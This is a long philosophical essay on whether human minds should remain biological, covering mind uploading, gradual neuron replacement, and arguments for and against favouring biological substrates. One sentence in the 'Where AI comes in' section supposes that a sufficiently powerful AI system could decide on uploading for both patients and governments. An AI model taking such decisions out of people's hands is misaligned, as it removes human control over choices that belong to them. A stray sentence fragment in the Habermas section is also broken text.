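# Should human minds stay biological? Consciousness, the body and moving to other substrates

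## What leaving the biological brain would mean

Every human mind so far has depended on a living brain. A mind's substrate is the physical material and mechanism that carry it. Neurons are one substrate, and computer chips might be another. A substrate transition would move some or all of a person's mental functions from the biological brain to another substrate. Nobody has moved a whole human mind or is close to doing so, but people have argued for decades about whether anyone should.

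Much of the argument depends on phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, such as what it is like to have a toothache. A mind moved to chips might act just as it did before but feel nothing. It might be conscious but be a different person, or it might be conscious and the same person but have lost something worth keeping. Biological essentialism here means the view that a human mind must stay in living human tissue to remain conscious, to remain the same person, or to keep its value. Critics who see no good reason to favour carbon-based life call this preference carbon chauvinism.

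The wish to leave biology behind is older than the computer. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) finds disembodied brains in a 1929 work by the scientist J.D. Bernal, and electronic storage of personalities in a 1972 book by Robert Ettinger, who founded the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Both men are considered forerunners of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human physical and mental limits through technology. Farman notes that some writers divide the movement into a carbon-based wing, which wants to enhance human beings, and a silicon-based wing, which is interested in mind, consciousness and eventually superintelligence. A biological essentialist can accept much of what the carbon-based wing wants, but disagrees with the silicon-based wing.

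### From implants to uploads

The smallest step is an implant that does the work of a sense organ. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses and delivers them to the auditory nerve, and the living brain processes the signals. In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher says he doesn't doubt that people with cochlear or retinal implants have some sort of hearing or sight, and asks why he should doubt it if other parts of the brain were replaced by functional equivalents. One possible answer is that a cochlear implant only sends signals to the brain and doesn't replace any part of it.

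A prosthesis for a single brain function would move part of the mind's work out of the biological brain. Suppose a stroke destroys the region that forms new memories, and surgeons replace it with a circuit that takes in and sends out the same signals as the lost tissue did. The rest of the brain is still living tissue, but an artificial device now helps form memories. The philosopher Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines that such circuits could be placed where the tissue was or run on a computer linked to the brain.

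Gradual replacement carries this to the end by exchanging a brain's parts for artificial ones, a few at a time, while the person stays awake and functioning. Chalmers describes the version that philosophers discuss most. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns how it behaves and what it connects to, and replaces it once the imitation is good enough. The device then moves to the next neuron. After months or years (or hours, if the engineering allows), no neurons remain. If every part does exactly what its predecessor did, the person behaves the same way throughout and need not notice any change.

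The alternative is to scan the brain and build a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. An upload is an emulation of a particular person, meant to continue that person's mental life. Scanning at the necessary resolution currently destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories now do this with animals. They fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections that are often just tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram does not establish how strongly the connections act or how readily each cell fires, so modellers also want recordings of the brain at work, which they have to make while the animal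 is alive. A person seeking this kind of upload would presumably have to undergo a long period of recording and then die before the scan.

Building a chatbot from someone's letters is different from emulating their mind, although people sometimes offer it as a cheap kind of immortality. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

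The last step in the range is a scan that leaves the original alive. Chalmers wrote that no technology on the horizon could do this in enough detail. If one arrived, the patient and the copy would both claim the same name, marriage and bank account.

Many people consider slow methods safer than sudden ones because they believe that gradual replacement keeps the person, while scanning and copying makes a new one. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, think this preference is mistaken because the two procedures are equivalent as far as personal identity goes.

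### Three readings of "biological"

The rule that human minds must stay biological could mean that the mind's substrate must be made of carbon, that the substrate must be living tissue, or that the mind must belong to a human organism.

The carbon reading can't be what anyone wants. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a working 16-bit microprocessor out of more than 14,000 carbon-nanotube transistors. According to MIT News' *MIT engineers build advanced microprocessor out of carbon nanotubes*, it ran the full instruction set of an open-source chip design and printed a greeting. That chip is far too small to emulate a brain. But make a big enough computer of the same kind, run an upload on it, and the upload passes the carbon test. (The chip also contains metal and oxide. A brain, for its part, is mostly water.)

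On a more charitable version, carbon matters because only carbon has chemistry rich enough for life and consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a long survey of theories of consciousness as they apply to AI, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat this as a stance more than a theory, and point out that even on this view somebody could conceivably design an artificial carbon-based system that qualifies. They also discuss the philosopher Ned Block, who takes very seriously the idea that consciousness needs "meat". Block has in mind a mechanism, the way neurons signal to each other through chemicals as well as electricity, and he does not claim that the particular ions involved are essential. So it's better to say "alive" than to use "carbon" as shorthand for it.

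A more serious requirement is that the mind stay in living tissue. This rule would allow a surgeon to replace dying neurons with new ones grown from the patient's own cells, but it would forbid the end state of gradual replacement, in which no living tissue remains. The rule is vague about the stages in between. After the memory prosthesis, the mind is still mostly in living tissue, and a defender of the rule has to say whether that is enough.

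Being a human organism is a different requirement from being made of living tissue. It is stricter in one way, because human brain tissue in a laboratory dish is alive but isn't a human organism. It may be looser in another. Suppose devices have replaced all of a woman's neurons, while her heart still beats and her gut still digests. Her mind no longer runs on living tissue, but one could argue that she is still a human organism with an artificial organ. One could also argue that an animal without its own brain has stopped being that animal. Chalmers uses the heading "biological" both for theories that require the brain to survive and for theories that require the organism to survive. That does no harm for most purposes, but the difference matters in this case, where the brain is gone and the organism may have survived.

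### Material and body

Embodiment means having a body through which one senses, acts and regulates oneself. That body may be biological, robotic or simulated, so whether someone has a body is a separate question from what she is made of. People easily confuse the two and assume that someone no longer made of flesh would no longer have a body.

| | Has a body | Lacks a body |
|---|---|---|
| Biological material | A human being | Human neural tissue in a laboratory dish |
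| Artificial material | Eon Systems' model of a fly brain, driving a simulated fly | A language model that only exchanges text |

The table sorts systems by their make-up and doesn't imply that all four are conscious. In the fly's case, a walking virtual body is also poor evidence that anyone has copied the right brain. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced in 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of the model walking a virtual body around. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that a University of Washington group, which already had a similar project under way, posted its results about two weeks later. The group had attached the simulated wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly body, trained the combination by trial and error, and got it to walk too. Eon's own head of engineering conceded that the company's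 model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

An upload could fall in either cell of the bottom row. Chalmers gives his imagined upload artificial eyes, ears and limbs, in the ordinary world or a virtual one. Chandaria and colleagues consider androids, drones, vehicles, swarms of tiny robots and hybrids of tissue and machine. They note that, on some theories, the kind of body would shape what the experience is like. The distinction between the two cells matters because two common objections to uploading apply to different parts of the table. Someone who says "silicon can't feel" is objecting to the bottom row, while someone who says "I would miss swimming" is objecting to the right-hand column and might be satisfied with a good enough artificial body.

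### Four claims under one name

Biological essentialism also bundles together several claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that only living tissue can be conscious. This is a strict form of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which a certain organisation produces consciousness but only living things can achieve it, from a strong version, in which the living mechanism is itself part of what consciousness is. The main rival is functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised and what its parts do, not on what they are made of. Functionalists often compare the mind to a heart, since anything that pumps blood in the right way is a heart, whether it is made of muscle or titanium.

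Functionalists often also accept substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could exist in any material with the right organisation. Substrate flexibility is the more cautious claim that consciousness can arise in several kinds of material, though perhaps not in all. Functionalists needn't believe that a computer could be conscious. They might hold that the relevant functions include regulating hormones and keeping a body alive, which involves more than processing data. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, mainly because he knows of no principled reason why neurons could support consciousness but silicon couldn't.

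Another claim is that only the same organism is the same person. Chalmers shows why identity is a separate question from consciousness by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin is as conscious as he is and has the same experiences, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead.

There is also a claim about value, that bodily human life is worth something in itself, beyond the experiences it makes possible, and a claim about policy, that staying biological is prudent for now.

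Each of the four claims can be true when the other three are false. If only living tissue is conscious, a person might still survive a move into a new brain of living tissue, so the identity claim could be false. The consciousness claim also implies nothing about the value of the old body, and a ban on uploading could still be bad policy, for instance if it kept dying people from taking a small chance when they had nothing to lose. If only the identity claim is true, uploads are conscious, but each one is a new person. The value claim could be right even if uploading preserved both consciousness and identity, much as an emigrant survives the voyage but still loses a country. The prudence claim can hold even if the others are false, as long as they are uncertain, just as it can be sensible to refuse an untested drug that later turns out to work.

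Some people hold the claims in odd combinations. Chalmers, for example, rejects the consciousness claim and leans against the identity claim, but still writes that he "would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading".

The label "essentialism" has an older and uglier use in debates about sex, race and species, where it means the idea that all members of a group share a fixed inner nature that explains what they are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* describes the historical concept of race as holding that an inherited biological foundation gives all and only the members of one race a common set of characteristics. The philosopher of biology Brigandt cautions in *Biological species* that the meaning of "essentialism" depends on the debate. Here the word concerns what any human mind needs and implies nothing about differences between groups of people, so someone can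 reject essentialism about race and sex and still think that minds need neurons.

### Where AI comes in

AI affects the question in three ways. First, it speeds up the science. Zanichelli and colleagues credit faster electron microscopy and AI-driven tracing with cutting the cost of mapping a neuron from an estimated $16,500 in the first complete map of a roundworm's nervous system to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Second, it increases the disadvantages of staying biological. Chalmers thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their "biological core" in the long run, and Farman reports that transhumanists expect machine intelligence to make biological humans obsolete. Third, AI systems may advise on the choice or make it. A patient could ask one whether an upload would still be her, a government could ask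 one whether to permit the procedure, and a system with enough power could decide for both of them.

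## The case for keeping human life biological

A patient might want to stay in her body even if she knew that her upload would be conscious and would still be her. Is that reasonable, or is it just attachment to the familiar? Several very different thinkers have offered reasons for it. Catholic theologians regard the body as a gift. The bioethicist Leon Kass and the philosopher Bernard Williams think that a human life needs an end. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries about people designing other people, and the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Nicholas Agar defend loyalty to what we already have and are. Most of them were writing about other subjects, such as ageing or genetics, and some of their arguments are much weaker when applied to uploading.

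### The body as a gift

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) criticises transhumanism and posthumanism. In its radical forms, posthumanism is the hope that humans, machines and the environment will merge until humanity enters a new evolutionary stage. Leo objects to treating the human being as something to perfect or surpass, not to the technology itself. He argues that people who think this way find it easier to accept that some lives are less worthy, and then to make the most vulnerable suffer for the sake of progress.

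Leo also thinks that limits are good for us. He writes that human beings often flourish through illness, old age and weakness, which people tend to see as defects to correct. Someone who fails, falls ill or loses a person she loves may learn compassion, find that others stand by her and, if she is a believer, meet God. Leo accepts that it is right to relieve suffering, but he thinks that eliminating it entirely would also extinguish love and desire, and that a life beyond all limits would no longer be human.

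Fernández, the head of the Vatican's doctrine office, says in *Address by His Eminence Card. Victor Manuel Fernández* that gratitude for new medical care is beyond question, but that it is a mistake to make overcoming every limit the ultimate ideal. By that standard, a memory prosthesis for a stroke patient seems acceptable, but a healthy person leaving their biological body does not.

Fernández also heads the International Theological Commission, and in February 2026, with Leo's approval, he authorised publication of its *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* In it, the commission's theologians object to the idea that self-awareness is information that could be transferred to a medium tougher than flesh. They also think that a person who keeps remodelling her body comes to own a body instead of being one. In their view, the soul organises matter into a living body, and having a body is essential to who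 a person is. The body also shows each of us that we came from other people. They ask people to accept it as a gift and not treat it as raw material. They also draw on disability, arguing that dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life and that a disability can be part of who someone is. They compare the wish to free the person from body, community and history to Gnosticism, an ancient religious current that sought salvation in escape from the material world.

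Someone who accepts all this will say that the patient in the opening example has been misinformed, because if body and soul form a unity, no scan can transfer her without her body. Part of the theological case is therefore a claim about identity, which would be false if the person did survive the transfer. The claim about value, that a received body is worth more than a chosen one, could still be true.

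The argument from limits doesn't obviously apply to uploads. An upload could still fail at things, be rejected, and lose the people she loves, and her hardware could break. She would have escaped some limits and acquired others, but Leo criticizes the dream of escaping all of them. He also says the essence of our humanity is the capacity for relationship and love. If so, an upload who still loves her husband has kept that essence, and a critic could accept Leo's account of what matters while denying that it requires neurons.

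Some Christians want to go further. In *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a reflection on the encyclical, a Christian transhumanist agrees with Leo about human dignity and calls AI development increasingly reckless. But the writer suspects that Christian humanism, a Renaissance philosophy, lacks the intellectual tools for a digital age. In this view, technology could help people become "more than human" by fulfilling their humanity in faith, hope and love rather than escaping it. One reader asked in a comment why the movement doesn't say "more fully human", since "more than human" makes it sound as if God's creating humans was not enough.

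I say "could help" because the piece doesn't explain which technologies would do this, or answer the commission on the body.

A Christian could argue the point more strongly, because the Church already teaches that the dead will rise with transformed bodies and so can't hold that a person must keep her body in its present state. The International Theological Commission would answer that God gives that transformation, that nobody can engineer it, and that it raises the flesh instead of discarding it. This answer will satisfy believers, but people who don't think anyone gave them their bodies will need another reason to keep them.

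### A life that ends

Kass offers a reason that doesn't depend on God. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (the Hebrew toast means "to life"), a First Things essay based on a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000, he lists four benefits of mortality. First, it keeps people interested in life. He doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 percent more tennis, or that someone who had run Microsoft for a quarter of a century would know what to do next. Second, it makes people serious, because a deadline pushes them to do something worthwhile, while Homer's immortal gods lead frivolous lives. Third, he thinks we love things more, and find them more beautiful, when they won't last. Fourth, it makes nobility possible, because only someone who can die can give her life for something, either on a battlefield or by spending her years on other people.

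Kass ties human dignity to mortality. He argues that saying life would be better without death amounts to saying we would be better off as something other than human. In his view, anyone who chose immortality would gain a great good only by "turning into someone else". He adds that the wish never to age is hostile to children, who come to take our place.

Parts of Kass's argument are weak. If 25 percent more tennis brought only 5 percent more pleasure, that would still be a gain. Kass himself makes exceptions for learning and the best friendships, which seem able to grow indefinitely. These are large exceptions, because many people who want more time want it for learning and friendship. Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* argues that he begs the question, because he doesn't explain why a technology that lets people be human for longer should threaten their humanity.

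More importantly for uploading, Kass's argument is about how long people live, not what they are made of. A biological person who had been cured of ageing would lose every benefit he lists, while an upload with a fixed lifespan of ninety years would keep most of them. Kass could reply that a deadline doesn't focus people who can extend it at the last moment, and that an upload with backups can't sacrifice her life for anyone. That seems right, but *Indefinite Longevity (or the Dilemma of Vampires)*, a sympathetic article in First Things, raises a difficulty. People can accept a death they can't avoid, but once death is optional, it's much harder to ask anyone to choose it for the sake of love or greatness.

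Williams reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" is named after a Karel Čapek play about a woman who has used an elixir to stay 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose. Williams thinks death is usually bad for us because we have "categorical desires", such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. These desires don't depend on our expecting to be alive anyway, and they give us a reason to go on living. He thinks an endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it were me and my future made sense in light of what I want now.

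He doesn't think anyone could meet both conditions forever. If my character stays fixed, everything that could happen to a person like me will eventually have happened, and I will run out of categorical desires. If my character keeps changing so that life stays interesting, the person enjoying it a thousand years from now may care about nothing I care about, in which case I have no particular reason to want her future.

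Uploading sharpens the dilemma because an engineer could presumably adjust an upload so that she never got bored. Williams would call that a change of character and ask why she should want it. The philosopher John Martin Fischer developed the usual reply, which is that many pleasures are repeatable. People don't tire of music, meals or company for good if they leave enough time in between. Whether a very long life becomes unbearable probably depends on the person. Even if Williams is right about everyone, he has shown only that people should be able to stop living. The woman in the play could stop taking the elixir. An upload who could switch herself off would have the same option, and she might reasonably choose to live three hundred good years before using it.

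### Designers and the people they design

In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, Habermas argues that people can treat each other as equals only if each can see herself as the author of her own life. A child can see herself this way if her genes came about by chance, because nobody else chose them. But if her parents picked her talents to suit their own hopes, they became co-authors of her life without asking her. As a teenager she can reject the way they raised her, but she can't reject her genes, and she can never choose her parents' genes in return. Habermas thinks this one-sided relation has no place among equals. He makes an exception for choosing genes to prevent serious disease, since parents can safely assume the child would agree.

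Critics point out that parents already shape children in ways that are hard to undo, for example by choosing their first language. A child whose genes are random didn't choose them and can't revise them either. Habermas therefore has to say that another person's intention makes the difference, even when the genes would have been the same without it.

how anyone could settle that without hearing from people who had grown up this way.

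Habermas's argument doesn't directly apply to an adult who uploads herself, because nobody else has designed her, and if she later regrets uploading, she can blame only her earlier self. It does apply to parents who upload a child, a company that builds a new mind out of parts of old ones, or an operator who edits an emulation to make it work harder. The operator's power may even be worse than that of parents who choose a child's genes, because the parents choose once and an operator could make changes every week. But an upload who controlled her own settings could undo what someone had done to her, which a child with chosen genes can't do.

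Uploading may also weaken equality indirectly. Habermas thinks that our sense of equality depends on seeing one another as born and not made, and he worries about what would happen if that changed. The International Theological Commission fears that society will split into a superior, equipped humanity and a primitive one on its way to extinction. Adults who freely upload could cause this split without designing anybody. But this is a prediction about how people would treat each other, and good laws might prevent the split. Unequal wealth could also produce much the same split among people who all have ordinary brains.

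### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He gives three reasons. People value some things as the particular things they are, and not just for the amount of value in them. They also value things because of a special relation to them, as a man might value his grandfather's watch. And Cohen thinks we should accept some things as given instead of shaping them to our wishes.

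Applied to uploading, the argument from particular value goes like this:

1. A living human body, and the life someone leads in it, are valuable as the particular things they are, and not only for the experiences they make possible.
2. When something is valuable in that way, people have a reason to keep it, even if they could replace it with something more valuable.
3. Destructive uploading replaces the body and its life with something else.
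4. So people have a reason not to upload, even if the upload would have a better life.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Anyone who thinks we should always produce as much value as possible will reject it, because on that view replacing something with something better is an improvement. But most people don't treat what they love that way. Few parents would swap their child for a slightly nicer one. A critic can reply that this is only love, a welcome bias that shouldn't be turned into a principle covering things we have no attachment to.

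Philosophers who share Cohen's intuition also disagree about what explains it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting versions of conservatism. He raises problems for the first two and suggests that the object-affecting version can solve them. If the reason to preserve something lies in what happens to the object, the strength of that reason depends on which object uploading destroys. If the person dies in the scanner, the loss is enormous, but then the argument depends on the claim that uploading doesn't preserve identity. If she survives, uploading destroys her old body, and losing that looks more like losing a childhood home.

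Whether the third premise holds depends on the procedure. A scan that leaves the original alive destroys nothing, so Cohen's argument gives no reason against it. Gradual replacement is harder to judge. When masons replace the stones of a cathedral over centuries, people consider the cathedral preserved, but they might not if the masons replaced the stones with steel. The argument has very little force for a patient who will die within weeks, because refusing the scan would not conserve her body.

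Cohen's argument is stronger when applied to humanity as a whole. Bodily human life continues if one woman uploads, but if everyone does, a form of life with its own births, meals, sports and funerals ends, and a happier digital civilisation would replace it. Someone could believe that each person is free to upload and still think it would be a terrible shame if nobody stayed biological.

However, Cohen's argument supports keeping whatever valuable thing already exists, whether or not it is biological. If uploads had been living good lives for five hundred years, his reasoning would be a reason not to move them back into biological bodies. Critics who suspect a mere preference for the status quo can use the reversal test, in which they ask whether people who oppose a change would also oppose a change in the other direction. A follower of Cohen can readily oppose both, but only by giving up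 the claim that living tissue is better than the alternatives.

### Values for our species

Agar thinks that being human matters. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against radical enhancement, which means raising human abilities far beyond anything now possible for us. He thinks some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but may not be for members of another. People admire a fast marathon, even though a car would cover the course sooner, because they know roughly what it is like to run. A being that could run as fast as a car might not see the point. If people became such beings, they would lose many of the things that now give their lives meaning. They would gain new pleasures that were good for the beings they had become, but that doesn't make those pleasures attractive to us now. Agar's separate argument about uploading is a wager that depends on whether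 uploads are conscious.

The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* argues similarly against roboticists who look forward to life without bodies. These roboticists have to describe that future in terms that appeal to humans, but a machine with perfect memory, different senses and much faster thought might share none of our interests. Most people's identities are also bound up with their bodies, so the change might amount to "the death of the self". The article compares us to a distant lemur-like ancestor, which would react to our world with fear and confusion.

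The lemur's fear, though, isn't evidence that human life is worse than a lemur's. The same article compares the machine and its human predecessor to an adult and the baby she once was, which weakens the argument. A baby can't appreciate most of what adults care about, yet nobody thinks babies would be better off staying babies. Agar can answer that growing up is part of a human life and leaving the species isn't, but this helps him only if the boundary of the species matters morally.

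In "On Human Nature" (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that species are historical lineages. An organism belongs to one because of its ancestry, not because of an inner nature that all members share. Species vary and evolve, so any trait that all humans and no other creatures have would be a temporary accident. Hull saw no reason why people must be essentially the same to have rights, and he distrusted moral theories that rely on a fixed human nature.

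Agar doesn't need to claim that humans have an essence. He can say that radical enhancement would put things that most people now care about out of reach. This is plausible, but weaker than it first appears, because it is only a claim about what is typical. Somebody who has never cared for sport, food or touch, and who wants above all to do mathematics for a thousand years, would lose less than most of us. The claim also concerns how much a person changes rather than whether they stay biological. An upload who thinks at ordinary speed and has a convincing simulated body might still enjoy a marathon, while a biological person with a heavily engineered brain might not.

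### Choice, norm or prohibition

Any of these arguments can support a personal choice. A woman who would rather die at ninety in the body she was born with has good reasons, and she doesn't need proof that uploads can't feel. Kass and Williams are most convincing in support of such a choice, because both describe what makes a life worth living, and people differ about that. Kass ends by urging his listeners to resist the lure of conquering death, which an individual can choose to do.

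A shared norm needs reasons that people can hold in common. One, from Cohen, is that the end of bodily human life as a whole would be a loss to more than the people who left it. Another is Leo's concern for the vulnerable, which an atheist can share. If most people came to see the biological body as a defect, they might think less of those who couldn't afford to leave it or didn't want to. These reasons favour preserving biological life as a respected and well-supported way to live, but they don't require every individual to stay biological.

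It is much harder to justify a prohibition on these grounds. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains Cohen's essay, describes his bias as non-absolute, so other values can outweigh it. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour this truth when it conflicts with others, and partly disagrees with him. Unless it is weighed against other values, a reason to keep bodies doesn't justify a government in stopping a dying man from giving his up. The belief that the body is a gift from God may bind a Catholic's conscience, but it is a poor basis for a law that also covers people who don't believe it. Only Habermas's argument leads naturally to a ban, and that ban would cover designing or altering other people without their consent, leaving an adult free to upload herself.

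## The case that the requirement is a bias

Kass, Cohen and Agar offer different reasons for keeping human life biological, but all of them recommend roughly the life that humans already have. Critics find this suspicious, because if people had always been made of something else, philosophers might now be defending that just as eloquently. The critics argue that favouring biological minds is unfair to other minds, as racism is unfair to other races, and that people favour biology because they are used to it and look for reasons afterwards.

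### What equal moral status requires

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a person does and a rock doesn't. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) propose a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have "the same functionality and the same conscious experience" and differ only in substrate. They argue that rejecting this principle would be much like racism, because substrate has no more fundamental moral significance than skin colour. Bostrom (2001) had already written in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* that "carbon-chauvinism is objectionable on the same grounds as racism".

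Suppose a doctor scans a woman after a car accident and finds that her skull has contained silicon since birth. Suppose also that her pain feels exactly as it would to anyone else. The scan gives the doctor no reason to stop caring about her pain.

The principle is hard to deny, partly because it covers only beings with the same functions and the same experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say explicitly that it doesn't imply that a digital computer could be conscious, and they accept that substrate matters when it affects what a being can feel or do. A biological naturalist can therefore accept the principle and still hold that no silicon system will ever meet its conditions. The principle also doesn't cover an upload who thinks a thousand times faster than her neighbours, because her functions differ from theirs. Bostrom and Yudkowsky cover her case with a separate argument that an AI system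 would have full moral status if it could feel and had higher mental abilities similar to a normal adult's.

Equal moral status doesn't oblige anyone to permit or promote a transition to other substrates. Danes and Swedes have equal moral status, but no Dane has to become Swedish. Under this principle, it is wrong for a law to take away an upload's vote because she has no neurons. But a person can accept the principle and still prefer not to be an upload, and whether a government may forbid people to make uploads is a separate question.

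Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defend a similar view in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, so a being's underlying architecture matters only through its effects on those properties. Because they include social properties, an opponent could argue that an upload with no family or neighbours has weaker claims on us, but that argument would also apply to a hermit.

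### Race, species and loyalty

*Science and Speciesism* recounts that the philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism", which he defined as a prejudice in favour of the interests of one's own species. Critics of speciesism hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration. On their view, if a burn would hurt a pig as much as it would hurt a child, the pig's pain doesn't count for less because it is a pig's. The same reasoning can be extended to substrate, because if being human doesn't make someone's pain more important, it is hard to see why having neurons would.

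The comparison with racism is weakest where consciousness is in doubt. Nobody has a serious reason to doubt that people of every race feel pain, but some serious theories imply that silicon feels nothing. Someone who holds such a theory may be wrong about the facts without being bigoted. But doubts about whether others feel pain can be convenient, and they have been wrong before. Surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia into the 1980s, partly because many doubted that newborns felt pain.

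Williams, the philosopher who argued that an endless life would become unbearable, also wrote the best-known defence of favouring humans, a late lecture called "The Human Prejudice". In his own summary, quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he says that people who call this attitude a prejudice are themselves trying to project "human attitudes onto the universe". He argues that nothing is important to the universe, so humans are neither more important to it than pigs nor equally important. People can only value things from their own point of view, and they value each other.

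Williams also thinks "she's a human being" works as a reason in a way that "he's white" doesn't. The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* mention his example of a burning building, where the fact that a human is trapped inside is a reason to help even if we know nothing else about the person. Racists seldom offer skin colour as their whole reason. They claim that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, and these claims are false. Williams then imagines wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thinks the question left to ask is "Which side are you on?", and that a human who weighed the aliens' case impartially would be missing the point.

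Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts, where it makes anyone with doubts look like a traitor. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against several complaints from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Savulescu thinks that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, ignores how arbitrary species membership is, and relies on a disputable theory that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what already motivates them. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) takes Williams's side against Savulescu in the debate over genetic enhancement.

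Williams seems right that favouring your own isn't always a prejudice. A father who saves his daughter from a fire before a stranger isn't prejudiced. But such loyalty has limits. He may buy his daughter a piano instead of giving the money away, but he may not steal one from a stranger. By the same reasoning, loyalty to humans might justify spending more on hospitals than on servers for uploads, but it couldn't make an upload's agony unimportant.

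It also isn't obvious who counts as one of us. Suppose a man's wife uploads her mind and still remembers their wedding, teases him about his driving and grieves for her mother. If he hears that she is trapped in a burning server room, he will probably try to save her. Williams's argument supports loyalty to human beings, but biological essentialists must also claim that she is no longer a human being.

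### The reversal test

The other accusation is that people prefer biology out of habit. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of its examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable power than others. Researchers asked them all to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the more reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3 percent preferred what they had and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one.

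Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant for proposals to change some quantity, such as average intelligence. If people think that raising it and lowering it would both have bad consequences overall, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord reason that a quantity which could take many values will usually have only a few local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if we were already at one.

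This test is hard to apply to substrate because "biological" isn't a quantity. The artificial share of a brain is a quantity, but for most people it is already zero and can't go lower. The test applies better to how long brains last. Anyone who thinks it would be bad for human brains to last five hundred years should also say whether it would be good if they lasted forty. The President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, addressed a similar question about lifespan. In a report, it expressed concern about longer lives, but said that it wouldn't favour returning to a shorter average lifespan either, and that the present average wasn't ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both shorter and longer maximum lifespans would be worse, it needs to explain why.

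That is a problem for people who praise fragility, but not for people who would accept a durable brain as long as it consisted of living tissue. To challenge the second group, a critic can ask us to imagine a civilisation of people born on a durable artificial substrate, who are as conscious as we are and have families, quarrels and jokes. Someone offers to move them into neurons. They would lose their backups, they would need oxygen every few minutes, and many of them would eventually get dementia. A few might accept out of curiosity or religious conviction, but most probably would not. Some might doubt that neurons could think at all, like the aliens in Terry Bisson's short story "They're Made Out of Meat", who can't believe that meat can think.

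If people born on silicon would refuse to leave it and we would refuse to leave neurons, some of the preference on each side probably comes from where people started. Some of it is still reasonable. We know that neurons can support consciousness, because we are conscious, but we don't know whether silicon can. People born on silicon would know that silicon can, but not whether neurons can. Each group would have good evidence that moving is risky, but that evidence would lose its force if somebody found out that both substrates can support consciousness.

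### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord also describe a more elaborate test to answer the objection that any change is too costly or too risky. In their story, a chemical in the water causes mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. People should surely take the therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which would leave everyone cleverer than before it came. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. If so, the therapy must have been worth having even without the chemical.

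A version for uploading might go like this:

1. A pollutant makes neurons wear out early. Doctors can replace the dying cells with durable artificial ones, so that brains last as long as they used to. Should people accept the replacements?
2. Decades later the pollutant disappears. The neurons people still have now last normally, and their artificial cells last much longer, so their brains will outlive those of their ancestors. Should they have the artificial cells taken out?
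3. If the answers are yes and no, there is a strong initial case for offering the same artificial cells to people who never met the pollutant.

The test requires people to count every drawback and risk at the second step, so they can't raise these again afterwards. But a biological naturalist, who thinks that artificial cells would slowly eliminate experience, can pass it by refusing the cells at the first step or demanding their removal at the second. The test counts only against people who accept that the cells work but still want to ban them for healthy people.

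### What can justify staying put

Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs can sometimes justify keeping the status quo. For example, the metric system is better than American units, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain. They doubt that such costs would outweigh the benefits of greater intelligence, because a society bears the costs once and keeps the benefits permanently. A destructive scan is different because, if it fails, the patient dies and gets no later benefits to offset the loss.

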